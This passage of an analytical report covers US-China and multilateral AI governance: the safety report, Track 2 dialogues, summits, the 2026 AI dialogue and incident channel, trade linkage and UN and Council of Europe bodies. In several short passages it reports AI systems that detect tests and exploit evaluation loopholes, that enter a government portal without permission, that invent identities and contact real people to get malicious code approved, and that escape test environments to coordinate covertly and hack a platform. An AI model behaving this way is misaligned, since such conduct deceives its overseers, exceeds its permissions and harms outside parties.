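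Although the US government did not take part in the report, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all reviewed the text. The Chinese government's nominee took part, but the list of reviewers includes no major Chinese developer.

The panel gave only technical feedback, and the report carries a disclaimer that it doesn't necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it. According to the report, its contributors agree that AI capabilities are improving faster than many experts anticipated, that the evidence for several risks has grown substantially, and that ways of managing those risks are improving but insufficient. They differ on how quickly capabilities will improve, how severe the risks may become and whether current safeguards will prove adequate.

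A negotiator could use the agreed points in a preamble, but the answers to the open questions would determine where to set a limit and how urgently to set it.

It has become more common for models to distinguish a test from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. Two institutes in the testing network could therefore agree on every setting, get the same reassuring result and both be wrong.

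The report also dates quickly. Its evidence stops in December 2025, four months before Anthropic gave its first partners access to Mythos. The team had published two interim updates between the first and second editions because AI capabilities were advancing so fast. Bengio had modest hopes for the report's effect. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, he did not expect the February summit in India to produce treaties, but thought that such meetings help governments coordinate informally.

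The contributors are only partly an epistemic community. They share standards of evidence but disagree about how dangerous AI will become, and they deliberately recommend no particular policy. This makes the report easier for governments with different aims to accept, and leaves those governments to decide how to respond.

### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Scientists who want a particular policy have organised separately. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together researchers, mostly from China and Western countries, to agree on joint statements. The dialogues took place in Oxford in 2023, in Beijing and Venice in 2024, and in Shanghai in July 2025. According to IDAIS, the Shanghai participants included Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. IAPS's *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts* reports that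 the Beijing Academy of AI has been closely involved.

Scientists at the Beijing meeting proposed red lines against developing AI systems that could copy or improve themselves autonomously, seek power or deceive their creators. Under the enforcement plan from their later Venice meeting, described in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, developers would have to show their own governments that their systems won't cross such lines, and countries could refuse market access to those that don't meet global standards. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) also called for emergency preparations and independent research on ways for one party to verify that another is keeping an agreement.

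These scientists fit Haas's description better than the contributors to the safety report do, because they share a policy as well as a method. They chose to take part, so a joint statement shows that some eminent Chinese and Western scientists agree, but it is little evidence of what others think. Their statements are also not independent of the safety report, because Hinton and Yao were both senior advisers to its 2026 edition.

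The closest match to these proposals in an official text is the companies' Seoul commitments, whose thresholds for intolerable risk came two months after the Beijing meeting proposed its red lines. The resemblance is weak evidence of influence, because Anthropic had published a policy with its own thresholds in 2023, which gave the companies a closer model to copy.

### How Brookings and Tsinghua kept talking

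Track 2 dialogues are unofficial talks between experts from different countries, often with officials informed of the results. Brookings and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy have run one on AI and national security since October 2019, with money from private foundations. By January 2025 they had held 11 rounds, in third countries or, during the pandemic, by video. Colin Kahl, who led the American delegation, had been a senior Pentagon official. A former vice foreign minister of China chaired the Tsinghua centre when the talks began.

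In Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025), participants in the talks say that each team wrote memos early on about how AI systems fail. Chris Meserole, who helped start the talks, says this mattered because a side that thinks the other doesn't understand the dangers expects it to rush, and so has a reason to cut corners too. In a stag hunt, such memos give each side some of the confidence it lacks that the other will hold back, though they can't show what either military actually does.

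The teams also used war games. Jacquelyn Schneider, who designed many of the scenarios, wrote about accidents that could have happened to either country, so that nobody had to defend their own government. Later, Americans and Chinese played on the same side to keep an AI error from escalating into a larger war. The choice of scenarios also showed which dangers each country worried about most.

The teams also compiled a glossary, which they published in August 2024. At a meeting in Munich that February, they discussed the first six entries, including "autonomous weapons systems" and "human-machine interaction". According to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, they compared definitions that government agencies in each country had already published and did not try to invent a shared one. The precedent for the glossary was a list of nuclear terms that the five recognised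 nuclear powers published in 2022 after ten years of discussion.

The Chinese participants remained more doubtful that artificial general intelligence would arrive soon, or at all. One of them, Dong Ting, attributed this partly to a Chinese view of learning as a process that never ends, and partly to Chinese companies' focus on practical applications. A government whose advisers share these doubts has less reason to negotiate limits on superintelligence, and it helps the other side to know this before proposing any.

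The dialogue continued through changes of president and steadily worsening relations, but Qian Xiao, the Tsinghua centre's deputy director, said that talks became harder as more sanctions came out and that political tension had limited their progress. Chip controls can therefore interfere with safety talks even when those talks are not about chips.

### From a shared view to a presidential statement

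On 16 November 2024 Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (White House, *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping*, 2024). Sullivan told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024).

Brookings reported in spring 2024 that its team and Tsinghua's had already agreed that humans, not AI systems, must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. That May, another unofficial group met in Thailand. One of its American members, the retired general Jack Shanahan, told DefenseScoop (2024) that AI in nuclear command was among the subjects serious enough to justify such talks.

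After Lima, Kahl said his team was proud that the presidents had endorsed a principle that participants in the dialogue had agreed on. Andrew Forrest, whose foundation helps pay for the talks, went further and credited the glossary with the progress. Both men had ties to the project and so had reason to judge it favorably.

Other evidence suggests the idea had several sources. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States had committed to keeping a human in the loop. In November 2023, Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* reported signs that China was open to keeping AI out of nuclear command. Sullivan writes that the Lima sentence took more than a year to negotiate, so officials were working on it well before Brookings described the two teams' agreement in print. The negotiation was difficult partly because Russia had opposed similar language in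 multilateral bodies, and China would have to distance itself from Russia. Sullivan calls unofficial talks valuable but doesn't credit them with the statement, and the readout doesn't mention them.

The dialogue therefore probably didn't originate the idea, but it may well have helped by giving each government early evidence that the other's experts could accept it, and giving Chinese specialists time to consider the question before their leaders had to answer it. The order of events and the participants' contacts make that plausible. Stronger evidence would have to come from the negotiators, for instance from a Chinese official who remembered using the teams' work.

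The statement doesn't provide for inspections or define control, so a human would still formally be in charge if an AI system advised a president to launch and left only minutes to decide. It was useful partly as a first step. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) suggested building on it with official talks about military AI. In September 2026 the US and Chinese governments agreed to hold an official dialogue on AI risks and benefits (Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026)).

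### What sceptics doubt

Sceptics point out that participants in unofficial dialogues can't commit anyone. Sullivan agrees that there is "no substitute" for direct talks between governments. R. David Edelman, a former American official who takes part in the Brookings dialogue, replies that the lack of authority is useful because governments can deny any connection with an idea that fails and adopt one that works. He adds that serving officials rarely have time for a hundred hours of discussion on one subject. His reply answers the objection for early exploration, but it is less convincing for anything that depends on secret information, such as how either military uses AI now, because the participants can't disclose that information and may not know it.

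Participants in unofficial dialogues may lack authority to different degrees. Chinese participants often work at institutions with close ties to the state, so their views may reach Beijing more reliably than American professors' views reach the White House. The Chinese participants may also be less free to depart from official positions. When a Chinese expert agrees to something, an American can't easily tell whether the expert is giving a personal opinion or passing on a message from Beijing.

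A second worry is that technical talks could help a rival build better models or weapons. IAPS's *Topics for Track IIs* suggests choosing safety methods with low "capabilities externalities", meaning they do little to make a model more capable. Its examples include ways to spot a system behaving dangerously and to discourage a model from seeking influence. Evaluations, which the paper also recommends discussing, are harder to share safely because a detailed test for whether a model can evade oversight also describes what a model would need to do to evade it. The Canadian institute's advice to publish the method and withhold the dangerous data would reduce that risk but make results harder for the other side to check.

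A government might also use talks to delay, letting its professors discuss restraint while its laboratories keep advancing quickly. That does limited harm as long as the other government gives nothing up while it waits. The US government, for example, kept tightening its chip controls while teams from Brookings and Tsinghua went on meeting. Delay would do more harm if a government put off its own safety rules in the hope of negotiating joint ones. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams had been meeting for nearly five years when they published a glossary, so joint rules could take a long time.

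## How AI issues rise on the agenda and get tied to trade

American and Chinese experts began their unofficial talks on AI and national security in 2019, but it took until September 2026 for their presidents to agree on a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. By then, tariff negotiators were leading the official talks.

Keohane and Nye expected fights over the agenda to matter more when issues have no fixed ranking. If security always came first, leaders would take up any danger from AI that counted as a security matter. Without that ranking, it competes with issues such as farm exports and drug smuggling for time when two presidents meet. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), a study of Washington, the political scientist John Kingdon found that an issue can advance when a recognised problem, a ready proposal and a favourable political mood coincide. Someone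 has usually prepared the proposal beforehand and waited for the opportunity.

Suppose an AI agent escapes from a laboratory and shuts down a hospital's computers in another country. Officials may disagree about what kind of problem this is. A health minister would talk about patient safety, a defence minister might suspect an attack, and a trade minister could use the case to keep out foreign software. Whoever sponsors the issue chooses how to describe it. That description influences which forum takes it up, and the forum determines who takes part. Trade negotiators know what a tariff cut is worth but may not know how to test a model. Engineers at a testing institute can do that, but they have nothing to offer in exchange for restraint.

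### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, sponsored the first AI summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023. ChatGPT had come out a year earlier, and in spring 2023 prominent researchers had warned that AI might cause human extinction. Sunak limited the subject to the risks of frontier AI and invited China despite objections from within his own party. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" in a joint declaration. Some participants already wanted a broader subject. In London that week, US Vice President Kamala Harris argued that existing harms, such as people losing health cover because of a faulty algorithm, deserved attention too.

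South Korea and Britain hosted the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, and made innovation and inclusivity official goals alongside safety. The broader agenda had not yet displaced safety. At the summit, 16 companies promised not to develop or deploy models whose risks they could not contain.

France devoted much of its AI Action Summit in February 2025 to jobs, culture and public services. President Macron used the occasion to announce €109 billion of investment in AI in France. US Vice President JD Vance told the audience that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". About 60 countries, including China, signed the final statement, but the United States and Britain refused. The British government wanted more attention to danger and complained that the statement had too little on national security.

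India, which had co-chaired the Paris meeting, held the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Its themes were people, planet and progress. India's technology minister counted more than $250 billion in infrastructure pledges. Almost 90 countries and organisations endorsed the declaration, this time including both the United States and China. AI companies also made promises in New Delhi, but these were to share statistics on how people use AI and to test models in more languages.

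Donald Trump was only partly responsible for the summits' shift away from safety. France chose the name of its summit in 2024, before his election, and had its own reasons for the change, since it wanted data centres and had a promising AI company in Mistral. India spoke for many countries whose main complaint about frontier AI is that they can't get enough of it. Trump's return meant that the most powerful government that might have insisted on safety no longer would.

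The broader agenda also attracted more governments. Countries without a frontier developer can contribute little to a discussion of dangerous capabilities, but they can gain a lot from one about chips and training. The number of endorsements roughly tripled between Bletchley Park and New Delhi, while the companies' promises became much less demanding. Safety work continued at a lower level in the testing network and the International AI Safety Report, so governments could draw on it when safety returned to the agenda.

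### How safety came back in 2026

Anthropic introduced Mythos, its model for finding software flaws, two months after the New Delhi summit. Cyberattacks are an easier subject for governments than superintelligence because finance and interior ministries already have staff who deal with them. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal without permission in June. In August it emerged that an Anthropic model had invented identities and contacted real people to get malicious code approved. The researcher Jacob Coxon then resigned from Anthropic, accusing AI companies of racing towards superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". Over the following weeks, Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Dario Amodei called for stricter regulation.

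Trump at first dismissed these fears as a "sick conspiracy" to help China win the AI race, while Chinese state-backed media called Amodei's warnings "fearmongering" meant to help the United States win it. Yet before the end of September the two governments had set up a dialogue on AI risks. The presidents had agreed in May to hold talks, so the alarm that month can't have started them, but it probably moved them up the agenda.

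American officials' language changed more than their policy did. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes a 10 November speech in which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that as the technology advances, "so will the need to engage in new areas of risk management". But in September Trump had said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. The safety issues that returned to the agenda were mostly accidents, misuse and human control. In the United States, Amodei and OpenAI were proposing limits on how capable a model may be, but such limits did not become an announced subject of the talks with China.

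In November 2026, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published the essay *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. According to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in an outlet this authoritative.

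The party closely controls *Qiushi*, so the essay's publication there suggests that officials may now discuss this danger without seeming to repeat American propaganda. That matters for a possible agreement because Chinese participants in unofficial talks had been more doubtful than Americans that such AI would arrive soon. But the essay is not a government decision, and it doesn't show how much growth or military advantage Beijing would give up to reduce the risk.

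### A bargain across two issues

Issue linkage means making agreement on one matter depend on agreement on another. Suppose an AI safety measure would benefit the United States but disadvantage China, perhaps by requiring it to disclose test results. Tariff relief would benefit China but disadvantage the United States. The values below are invented and show gains and losses relative to having no agreement.

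| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety measure | +3 | −1 |
| Tariff relief | −1 | +3 |
| Both together | +2 | +2 |

Considered separately, China would reject the safety measure and the United States would reject the tariff relief, but each country gains 2 if they adopt both. The economists Robert Tollison and Thomas Willett argued in 1979 that linking issues can make a deal possible when each issue alone has an obvious loser.

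If the tariff relief later becomes worthless to China, the package gives China −1 and the United States +2, so China will want to leave even though the safety measure hasn't changed. A court could cause this by striking down the tariff. In February 2026, the US Supreme Court struck down tariffs that Trump had imposed under emergency powers.

The bargain can hold even if the relief loses some of its value or China doubts that it will last. If the relief is worth v to China, the package is worth v − 1, so China has a reason to stay as long as v is above 1. If China thinks the relief will last with probability q and will otherwise be worth nothing, the package has an expected value of 3q − 1, and China will sign if q is more than one-third.

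The order in which the two sides deliver also matters. If China shares its test results first, it can't take them back, while the United States can restore a tariff within days. Once the United States had received its 3, it would gain 1 by withdrawing the tariff relief. China would therefore want to disclose its results a little at a time, in exchange for a tariff cut each time. If the United States instead made its tariff cuts permanent at the start, China would be tempted not to deliver, because it would get 3 without the safety measure and only 2 with it.

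Governments have made bargains of this kind before. After the United States rejected the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, the treaty could not take effect without Russia. In May 2004 the European Union agreed to support Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization, and Russia ratified the protocol that November. The protocol required little of Russia because Russian emissions had collapsed since 1990.

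A less successful case began with the US–Soviet trade agreement of 1972. Congress made normal trade terms for the Soviet Union depend on freer emigration, chiefly for Soviet Jews, and separately capped American export credits at $300 million. The cap made the deal worth much less to Moscow, which renounced the agreement in January 1975. Jewish emigration fell from about 35,000 in 1973 to about 13,000 in 1975, though the decline had started before the deal collapsed.

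The political scientist Ernst Haas argued in *Why Collaborate?* (1980) that agreements linking several issues last longer when the issues affect each other than when negotiators combine them only for leverage. Chips and limits on training affect each other, because more chips make a limit easier to break. Farm trade has no such connection to AI, so by this reasoning a bargain linking the two would be less likely to last.

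### The Beijing and Washington meetings

Trump's trip to Beijing in May 2026 was the first visit to China by a US president since 2017 (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). Relations were tense. On 15 May, Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) listed recent American sanctions on Chinese firms and a White House memo accusing Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" theft of frontier AI. On 19 May, the Chinese foreign ministry announced that the presidents had nevertheless agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026).

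Its first session took place on 20 September, as part of a round of trade talks at JPMorgan's headquarters in New York. Vice Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese team, and Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer led the American one. The talks lasted about eight hours and also covered tariffs and minerals, according to a Phoenix TV commentary in Chinese, *China-US trade talks warm up for the leaders' meeting* (2026). The United States had proposed the AI dialogue and a system of alerts, but made clear that its export controls on chips and chipmaking machines were not part of that agenda.

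Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. The two governments announced the AI dialogue and an incident channel, extended their trade truce to 10 January 2027 and agreed on reciprocal tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods. CBS News saw no major breakthrough, but quoted analysts who thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating.

The US and Chinese governments each published an account of what they had agreed on AI. The White House wording below comes from Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026), and the Chinese wording comes from Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

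| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Alerts | A bilateral channel for "SI incidents" | A bilateral channel for "AI incidents" |
| The term itself | Both leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | No such agreement |

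The two versions are so similar that officials must have worked from a common draft. Neither limits models, provides for inspections or sets a deadline for opening the channel.

The difference over "SI" is harmless as long as Washington uses the term for AI in general. If a later administration took it to mean AI far beyond human ability, as researchers do, almost no incident so far would qualify for an alert. Beijing's wording avoids this problem. China's text also gives a reason to be careful with American accounts of what China has accepted, because the White House said both sides had agreed to the new term, and the next day the Chinese government used "AI" throughout.

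Washington also wanted to keep the dialogue limited. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". That reservation leaves room for a bilateral agreement but makes it harder to extend to other countries.

### Shenzhen and the pledge on military decisions

Trade relations were strained in the weeks before the third meeting. In a call on 6 November, He Lifeng's team objected to recent American restrictions, according to Xinhua's Chinese report *He Lifeng holds video call with US Treasury Secretary and Trade Representative* (2026). Ten days later, Washington issued its rule on remote access to chips. When a reporter in Beijing asked that day about an American agreement with nine countries on AI supply chains, foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning criticised "closed and exclusive" circles but said that China and the United States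 were still in touch about the leaders' meeting (Zeng, 2026, for China News Service, in Chinese).

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, describes a warm meeting with few concrete results. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported that the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for their relationship and that Xi called for coordination to keep AI under human control. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) also reported an agreement on "minimum guardrails", but this is weak evidence because BigGo Finance is an aggregator and Xinhua mentioned no such agreement.

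Bessent's claim about military decisions deserves more weight because he had just returned from the meeting. But he gave two versions of it in a single television interview, quoted by AsiaOne. The first was that people should always have a part in "any military decisions that SI makes". The second was that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". If a general ordered an attack and an AI system then picked the targets without further approval, that would violate the first version but not the second.

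China's published account has only Xi's general call for human control, which is consistent with both versions but doesn't confirm either. No joint text appears to exist. The safest reading is that the presidents discussed the subject and neither objected to the principle. It is too early to treat the pledge as a rule that either army has accepted. The White House's September claim about "super intelligence" shows how an American official might describe a polite conversation as an agreement.

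Such a rule may fit better in the memorandum on crisis communication and prevention that the two militaries agreed in September to conclude as soon as possible. Military officers could at least define a major operation. However, the memorandum is separate from the AI dialogue, and AI in weapons could be left out of both because the military channel deals with crises and economic officials run the AI channel.

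### The November exchange and the alert channel

Bessent had said on 10 November that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the new dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. Public reports do not confirm that a separate session took place in November. The governments may count the presidents' conversation as the promised exchange, but it lasted an hour and also covered trade, Taiwan and Iran, which would have left little time for testing methods.

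Chinese officials had been vague about plans for the China-US AI dialogue since October. When a reporter asked Mao Ning when the dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend, she referred the question to the responsible department without naming it (Wallstreetcn's Chinese report *When will the first meeting of the China-US AI dialogue be held?*).

The trigger for an alert is also unclear. At the New York talks, the United States proposed covering incidents that threaten national security, but the September texts refer only to "incidents". Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the kind of notice each side would give is unknown as well. As of mid-November, neither government had announced who would staff the channel or what should happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks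 Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

These details decide whether a channel is useful. If an American company's agent escaped and began attacking Chinese networks, a quick warning could persuade Beijing that the attack was an accident, and might give Chinese engineers the information they need to stop it. But Washington would first have to learn of the escape from the company, decide it was serious enough to report, and admit an embarrassing failure to its main rival. Without a threshold agreed in advance, officials will be tempted to wait until they know more, and by then the warning may be useless.

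A hotline also works only if the other side answers. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a call with China's defence minister, and Beijing declined. The newspapers' comparison of the AI channel to the Cold War hotline is therefore slightly exaggerated so far.

The two governments might find it easiest to warn each other about problems that are not their own failures. Tsinghua CISS, a Tsinghua University centre that takes part in unofficial talks with Americans, recommends starting with misuse by non-state actors, especially cyberattacks and biological weapons. Both governments would gain from catching a criminal group, and neither would have to admit fault. Bessent, by contrast, describes the channel as one for serious incidents involving each side's own models. Warnings may be needed more in those cases, but governments are certainly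 more reluctant to give them.

### What it means that trade officials lead

When the US and China first discussed AI risks, in Geneva in 2024, the White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American team, according to Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy. The Chinese delegation came mainly from the foreign ministry. In 2026, Bessent and He Lifeng took over the subject as heads of their countries' trade teams. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that, according to China's commerce ministry, follow-up would stay within the trade consultations.

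This has practical advantages because the trade teams meet often, unlike the Geneva delegations, and their leaders can speak for their presidents. Bessent can also offer China tariff cuts in return for test results, whereas an American diplomat could only try to persuade it to share them. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group told Ng that easy deals on farm goods could build trust for harder subjects such as AI and chips.

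Tying AI issues to trade also has drawbacks. Trade talks are organized around deadlines and summits, and their leaders like results they can announce, while specialists need time to agree on the details of testing methods. A trade official may also treat safety as a concession to exchange for something else. If Beijing learns that Washington badly wants an incident channel, it has a reason to ask for something in return, even though it would benefit from the channel too.

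Neither government is known to have tied AI to trade in the sense of the example above, by making the AI dialogue conditional on tariff cuts. They announced AI and trade items in the same list in September, but this shows only that the same people negotiated them at the same time. In November, Xi still called for cooperation on AI safety three days after the new chip rule, which suggests that Beijing was not using the dialogue to punish the United States for its controls. Beijing may have held back because it valued the truce more than a protest.

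Tying the incident channel to trade would probably be a mistake. If an alert system benefits both sides on its own, it can pass without tariff relief, and linking it to tariffs only adds a way for it to fail. Limits on training are different, because China would probably want access to chips in return. The United States has kept chip controls off the agenda, so the trade officials have no announced mandate to offer chip access, the concession most closely connected to AI. They have the authority to offer tariff cuts, but those have little to do with AI.

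One alternative is to give the channel its own staff and calendar. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose a standing body modelled on the two militaries' talks about safety at sea. They argue that such talks last when meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides find them useful. But China cancelled the maritime talks in August 2022, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and they resumed only in 2024. A separate body would therefore protect AI talks from trade disputes, but not from a dispute over Taiwan.

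The purpose of the talks is also disputed. Former American officials interviewed for *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) said the talks give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. A Chinese official who reads that will have one more reason to disclose little, whichever ministry leads.

Trump and Xi expect to meet for a fourth time in mid-December, at the G20 summit of large economies in Miami. They still have to settle the tariff cuts and the future of the truce, which expires less than a month later. Washington has asked the G20 not to govern AI, so any progress on the AI safety dialogue would have to come from the two leaders' meeting. Neither government has announced an AI agreement for that meeting. If the leaders let the truce lapse, He Lifeng and Bessent would have to run the dialogue while their governments raised tariffs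 on each other.

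## What the existing multilateral bodies do

Trump and Xi can set up an alert channel without consulting anyone else. Most other governments have to pursue their interests in frontier AI through multilateral bodies, and they have many to choose from. These bodies collect evidence, hold discussions, publish principles, write treaties and standards, and train people in poorer countries. None of the bodies in the table can inspect a frontier model or order a developer to stop training one.

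| Function | Body | Members | Legal force | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared science | UN scientific panel on AI | 40 experts | None | Voted against it, though Americans serve | Chinese experts serve |
| Discussion | UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | All UN members; companies and scholars attend | None | Takes part | Takes part |
| Principles | OECD AI Principles | OECD members and some others | Non-binding | Yes | No, but backs the G20 version |
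| Principles | G7 code of conduct for AI developers | Seven rich democracies | Voluntary | Yes | No |
| Principles | UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of AI | 193 states adopted it | Non-binding | Has not adopted it | Yes |
| Binding law | Council of Europe convention | 20 states and the EU have signed | Binding once in force | Signed, not ratified | No |
| Technical standards | Joint AI committee of ISO and IEC | National standards bodies | Voluntary unless a law or contract requires them | Yes | Yes |
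| Help for poorer states | World AI Cooperation Organization | 38 founding members | Founded by treaty, no rules for AI so far | No | Founder and host |

The AI summits and the network of government testing institutes also issue declarations and guidance, so their work overlaps with that of several existing multilateral bodies. The United States and China both participate fully only in open discussion and technical standards, which don't require either country to accept limits on its models.

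### The UN's scientific panel

In September 2024, UN members agreed in the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding text on digital technology, to create a scientific panel on AI and a forum for governments. General Assembly resolution 79/325 set the terms for both in August 2025 and limited their work to non-military uses of AI.

The forty experts on the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI summarise existing research in a report each year. Between reports they can issue short thematic briefs, which get less scientific review. The UN's climate panel takes six to seven years to complete each round of reports, partly because governments help set the questions, review the drafts and approve the summaries. On that schedule, a report on AI would describe models several generations old.

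Governments disagreed about how independent the experts on the UN's AI panel should be. Tony Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes the talks in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026). The bloc wanted governments to give the panel some administrative guidance and have more say in nominating experts, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. All sides wanted to protect the panel from large technology companies, though four of its forty experts work mainly for American ones. Governments also wanted to limit the influence of UN agencies, because the agencies compete for mandates as donor funding shrinks. Negotiators could not agree on detailed principles, so they settled for a vague resolution.

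The General Assembly approved the panel's forty members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and the American delegate argued that the panel exceeded the UN's mandate. Americans still serve on the panel because its experts do not represent their governments. The panel can therefore keep working with scientists from a country whose government opposes it, but an American expert's agreement does not indicate what Washington will accept.

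The panel published its first report on 1 July 2026. Its central warning is that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page). The report also describes a dilemma for governments, which need evidence to act but may be too late if they wait until the evidence is clear. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the panel with the journalist Maria Ressa, said that science cannot guarantee that more capable AI won't cause catastrophic harm (Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026)).

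Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, and both the report and the UN panel review existing research, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between independent teams. The UN panel's main advantage is political. Its members come from all five UN regional groups, which makes it harder for a government in Africa or Latin America to dismiss its findings as the view of a few rich countries.

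### From Geneva to the Security Council

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, co-chaired by the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. The United Nations opened it to all governments, as well as to companies, academics and civil society. The proposed agenda ranged from AI's effects on society and culture to safety, open-source models and computing capacity for developing countries. With so many subjects to cover in two days, the many participants could state their positions but hardly negotiate over them. The meeting's terms provide for a summary by the co-chairs instead of binding rules.

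The United States argued in Geneva that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs, while China presented its cheap, open-source models as a public good that could narrow global inequality in AI, according to TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), which cites Reuters. Each government was defending its own industry. American companies have the most capable models and would be the first affected by any limit, and Chinese developers gain users abroad by giving their models away. In these arguments, neither government said much about what to do if a model becomes too dangerous to release. The second Dialogue will take place in New York in May 2027.

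The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches in the General Assembly's main debate in September, up from five speeches four years earlier. The increase shows that AI rose on the agenda, but a speech requesting cheaper chips and one calling for a halt to training would count equally.

As the session opened, the scientific panel published a brief on AI agents. It described how a swarm of OpenAI agents had escaped their test environments in July, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 23 September, France used its Security Council presidency to hold a ministerial briefing on frontier AI. This was the Council's first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control.

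France justified bringing AI to the Security Council, which deals with threats to peace, by arguing that AI makes expertise in cyberattacks and in biological and chemical weapons easier to obtain. The Council can also bind every UN member, which no other UN body dealing with AI can do, but the United States and China each have a veto. At the meeting, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned against a drift toward global governance. Xi arrived in Washington for his talks with Trump the same day.

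### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is the only treaty in the table with binding rules on AI. The Council, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened it for signature on 5 September 2024. Parties promise to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

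The Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights has not taken effect. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, according to eucrim, a journal on European criminal law. In late October 2026, the Dutch government's treaty database listed 20 states and the EU as signatories, including the United States, Britain, Canada, Japan and Israel. Only the EU had ratified it. The Council of Europe (2026) announced that the EU did so at a meeting in Moldova on 15 May.

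The Council of Europe's convention on AI needs five ratifications to take effect, including three from the Council's member states. The EU, which is not a member state, has provided one. If Andorra, Iceland, Liechtenstein and San Marino provided the other four, the first binding treaty on AI would take effect without the United States, where most frontier developers are based. The Biden administration signed the convention, but a signature alone does not bind the United States to its obligations. China took no part in the drafting and could join only by invitation once the convention is in force.

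A country can ratify the Council of Europe's AI convention without applying its obligations to much of frontier AI. The convention covers public authorities and companies acting for them, but each party decides whether to apply the same obligations directly to other companies or to take "other appropriate measures". Norway and the EU have chosen to apply them directly, and Ukraine has chosen other measures. Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first 'binding' treaty on AI and human rights* quotes the analyst Nick Reiners, who thinks this choice makes the treaty less binding than its signatories advertise. He also criticises its exemption for national security.

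The convention also exempts research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights. A laboratory could therefore train a very dangerous model without coming under the treaty until it began to test or deploy the model. The convention mainly addresses how governments and companies use AI on people, for instance to decide who gets a benefit or a prison sentence. It may do that well, but it was not designed to restrain a race to develop AI.

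### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a new international organisation for AI in July 2025. On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish it there. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial* (2026), a summary by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes it as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. Its stated aim is to promote cooperation and global governance so that AI develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". The summary does not mention inspections or limits on models.

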